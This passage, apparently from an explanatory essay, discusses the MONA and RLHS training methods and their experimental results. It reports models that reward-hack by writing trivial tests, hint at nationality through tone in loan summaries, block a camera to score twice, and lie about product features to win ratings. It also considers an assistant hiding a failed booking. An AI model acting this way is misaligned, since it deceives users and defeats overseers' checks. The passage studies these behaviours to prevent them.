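where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. In the laptop example, an overseer might approve of asking about the customer's budget, because the answer will plainly help. The same overseer would see no benefit to the customer in dismissing repairs.

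Farquhar and colleagues use a causal diagram to prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence its present scores, including the overseer's opinion, but not later situations or rewards. The proof is about what training rewards, so a model could still pursue a long-term plan for some other reason.

In Filan's interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (2025), Lindner, one of the MONA researchers, calls RLHF "kind of MONA already" because developers typically optimise a single response. MONA applies the same idea to agents that take many steps.

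The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both the same scores at each step:

- **Coding.** Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem, then a program to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, for example ones that all had the same answer. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on proper tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the programs were better.
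- **Loans.** The model summarised a loan application without mentioning nationality, then decided from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right decision every time and cash flow 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the summary's tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, it did about as well as it could without using nationality.
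- **A grid game.** A program had to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. By blocking the camera, it could push in two boxes and score twice. According to Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, the original team's data show that one ordinary algorithm cheated 91.5% of the time and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

The coding result depends partly on the grader. Filan pointed out that trivial tests are still correct, so a grader that checked only correctness would give them full marks under MONA too. Lindner replied that the grader, a language model, probably also gave higher scores to thorough tests, and that the team hadn't tried scoring correctness alone. MONA removed the reward for making the second step easy, but something else had to make good tests score higher than trivial ones.

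A drawback of MONA is that a model can't learn a good strategy if the overseer doesn't see its value. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players at first but later proved brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA. Lindner still expects MONA to produce systems better than their overseers, because he often recognises good research proposals that he wouldn't have thought of himself.

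The researchers don't recommend MONA for current systems, because they think these systems can do too little harm to justify its drawbacks. They also say MONA can't solve sycophancy, which can happen within a single reply.

### Judging after the consequences

One argument against relying on single-reply approval is that it can encourage sycophancy. A rater who judges advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and the advice itself can make that prediction too hopeful. The flattering GPT-4o update of 2025 came after OpenAI added a reward based on users' ratings of individual replies.

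In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested showing the judge the outcome before asking for a rating. In their main experiment, a chatbot advised a simulated customer choosing among three products. The chatbot could see each product's features, but the customer had to ask about them. One version of the chatbot learned from ratings the customer gave as soon as the conversation ended, and the other from ratings given after the simulation revealed whether the purchase met the customer's requirement.

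The researchers measured the actual benefit to the customer as

$$U = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the customer buys nothing} \\ -1 & \text{if the product fails the requirement} \\ \dfrac{\text{lowest suitable price}}{\text{price paid}} & \text{if it meets the requirement} \end{cases}$$

When ratings were immediate, satisfaction rose during training while the benefit fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, though none did. When ratings came after the outcome, the chatbot told the truth, and satisfaction and benefit both rose.

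The researchers then tested both versions on 200 people, half with each. Ratings are out of 5.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before seeing the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after seeing the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots almost equally until they learned what they had bought. This is good evidence that immediate approval can miss serious harm, even from a short conversation. But a language model supplied the ratings used in training, and the customer had no way to check the chatbot's claims. As in Wen and colleagues' reading task, the reward contained little information about the truth, so the result probably overstates the harm of training on ratings from raters who can check some facts.

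### Who should look ahead?

Farquhar and colleagues reply that judging after the outcome addresses flattery but brings back the incentive for longer schemes. In a variant of the loan experiment, they kept MONA's one-step training but based each summary's approval on the result of a loan decision, which a fixed copy of the model made after reading the summary. The model again learned to hint at nationality through tone, because the fixed copy responded to the hints.

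This also limits what single-turn training can guarantee. If each reply's score equalled $Q$, the expected result of the whole conversation, training one reply at a time would create the same incentives as ordinary multi-turn training. Zhang and colleagues' labels for clarifying questions are a mild example of this, because they let later results affect the score.

Liang and colleagues argue that their method avoids manipulation because it simulates the outcome independently of what the chatbot said. That works for facts such as a television's resolution, which the chatbot can't change. But the chatbot still influences what the customer decides, and a decision can keep the customer from learning that something went wrong.

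In the failed ticket booking, if the assistant says the booking succeeded, the traveller will discover the lie at the airport, and a rating given afterwards will be low. If the assistant instead talks the traveller out of going, the traveller won't find out that way, and the later rating may be good. An overseer who could see the tool's error message could reject both replies immediately, but one who saw only the conversation might approve both.

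Filan, drawing on an argument by the researcher Richard Ngo, notes that an overseer who looks ahead may correctly predict a pleasing result without seeing the bad means that will produce it. For example, the overseer might expect a business plan to make high profits but not notice that the profits depend on fraud. Approving the plan for its profits would then reward the fraud, even though training covers only one step. Lindner agrees that this could happen, especially if the overseer relies on a prediction market, but thinks it unlikely when a person imagines the steps.

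The two sides therefore disagree about whether the overseer should work out the consequences of a reply. With MONA, the overseer does, so the model learns only strategies whose value the overseer can see. With rewards based on outcomes, training finds whatever leads to good ratings, even by routes nobody foresaw. Outcomes seem the better guide when they are easy to check and the user can't be talked out of caring about them, as with the television, but they are a worse guide when the conversation may have changed the person who gives the final rating.

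MONA also needs an overseer good enough to train a useful model. Its grid game result relied on approval calculated from a policy that already did the task properly. Heath instead used simple models that learned to predict good and bad behaviour from examples. In the best run, the program never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Training lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and a program that usually fails has little chance to cheat, so the experiment can't show whether longer training would make the program competent or bring the cheating back.
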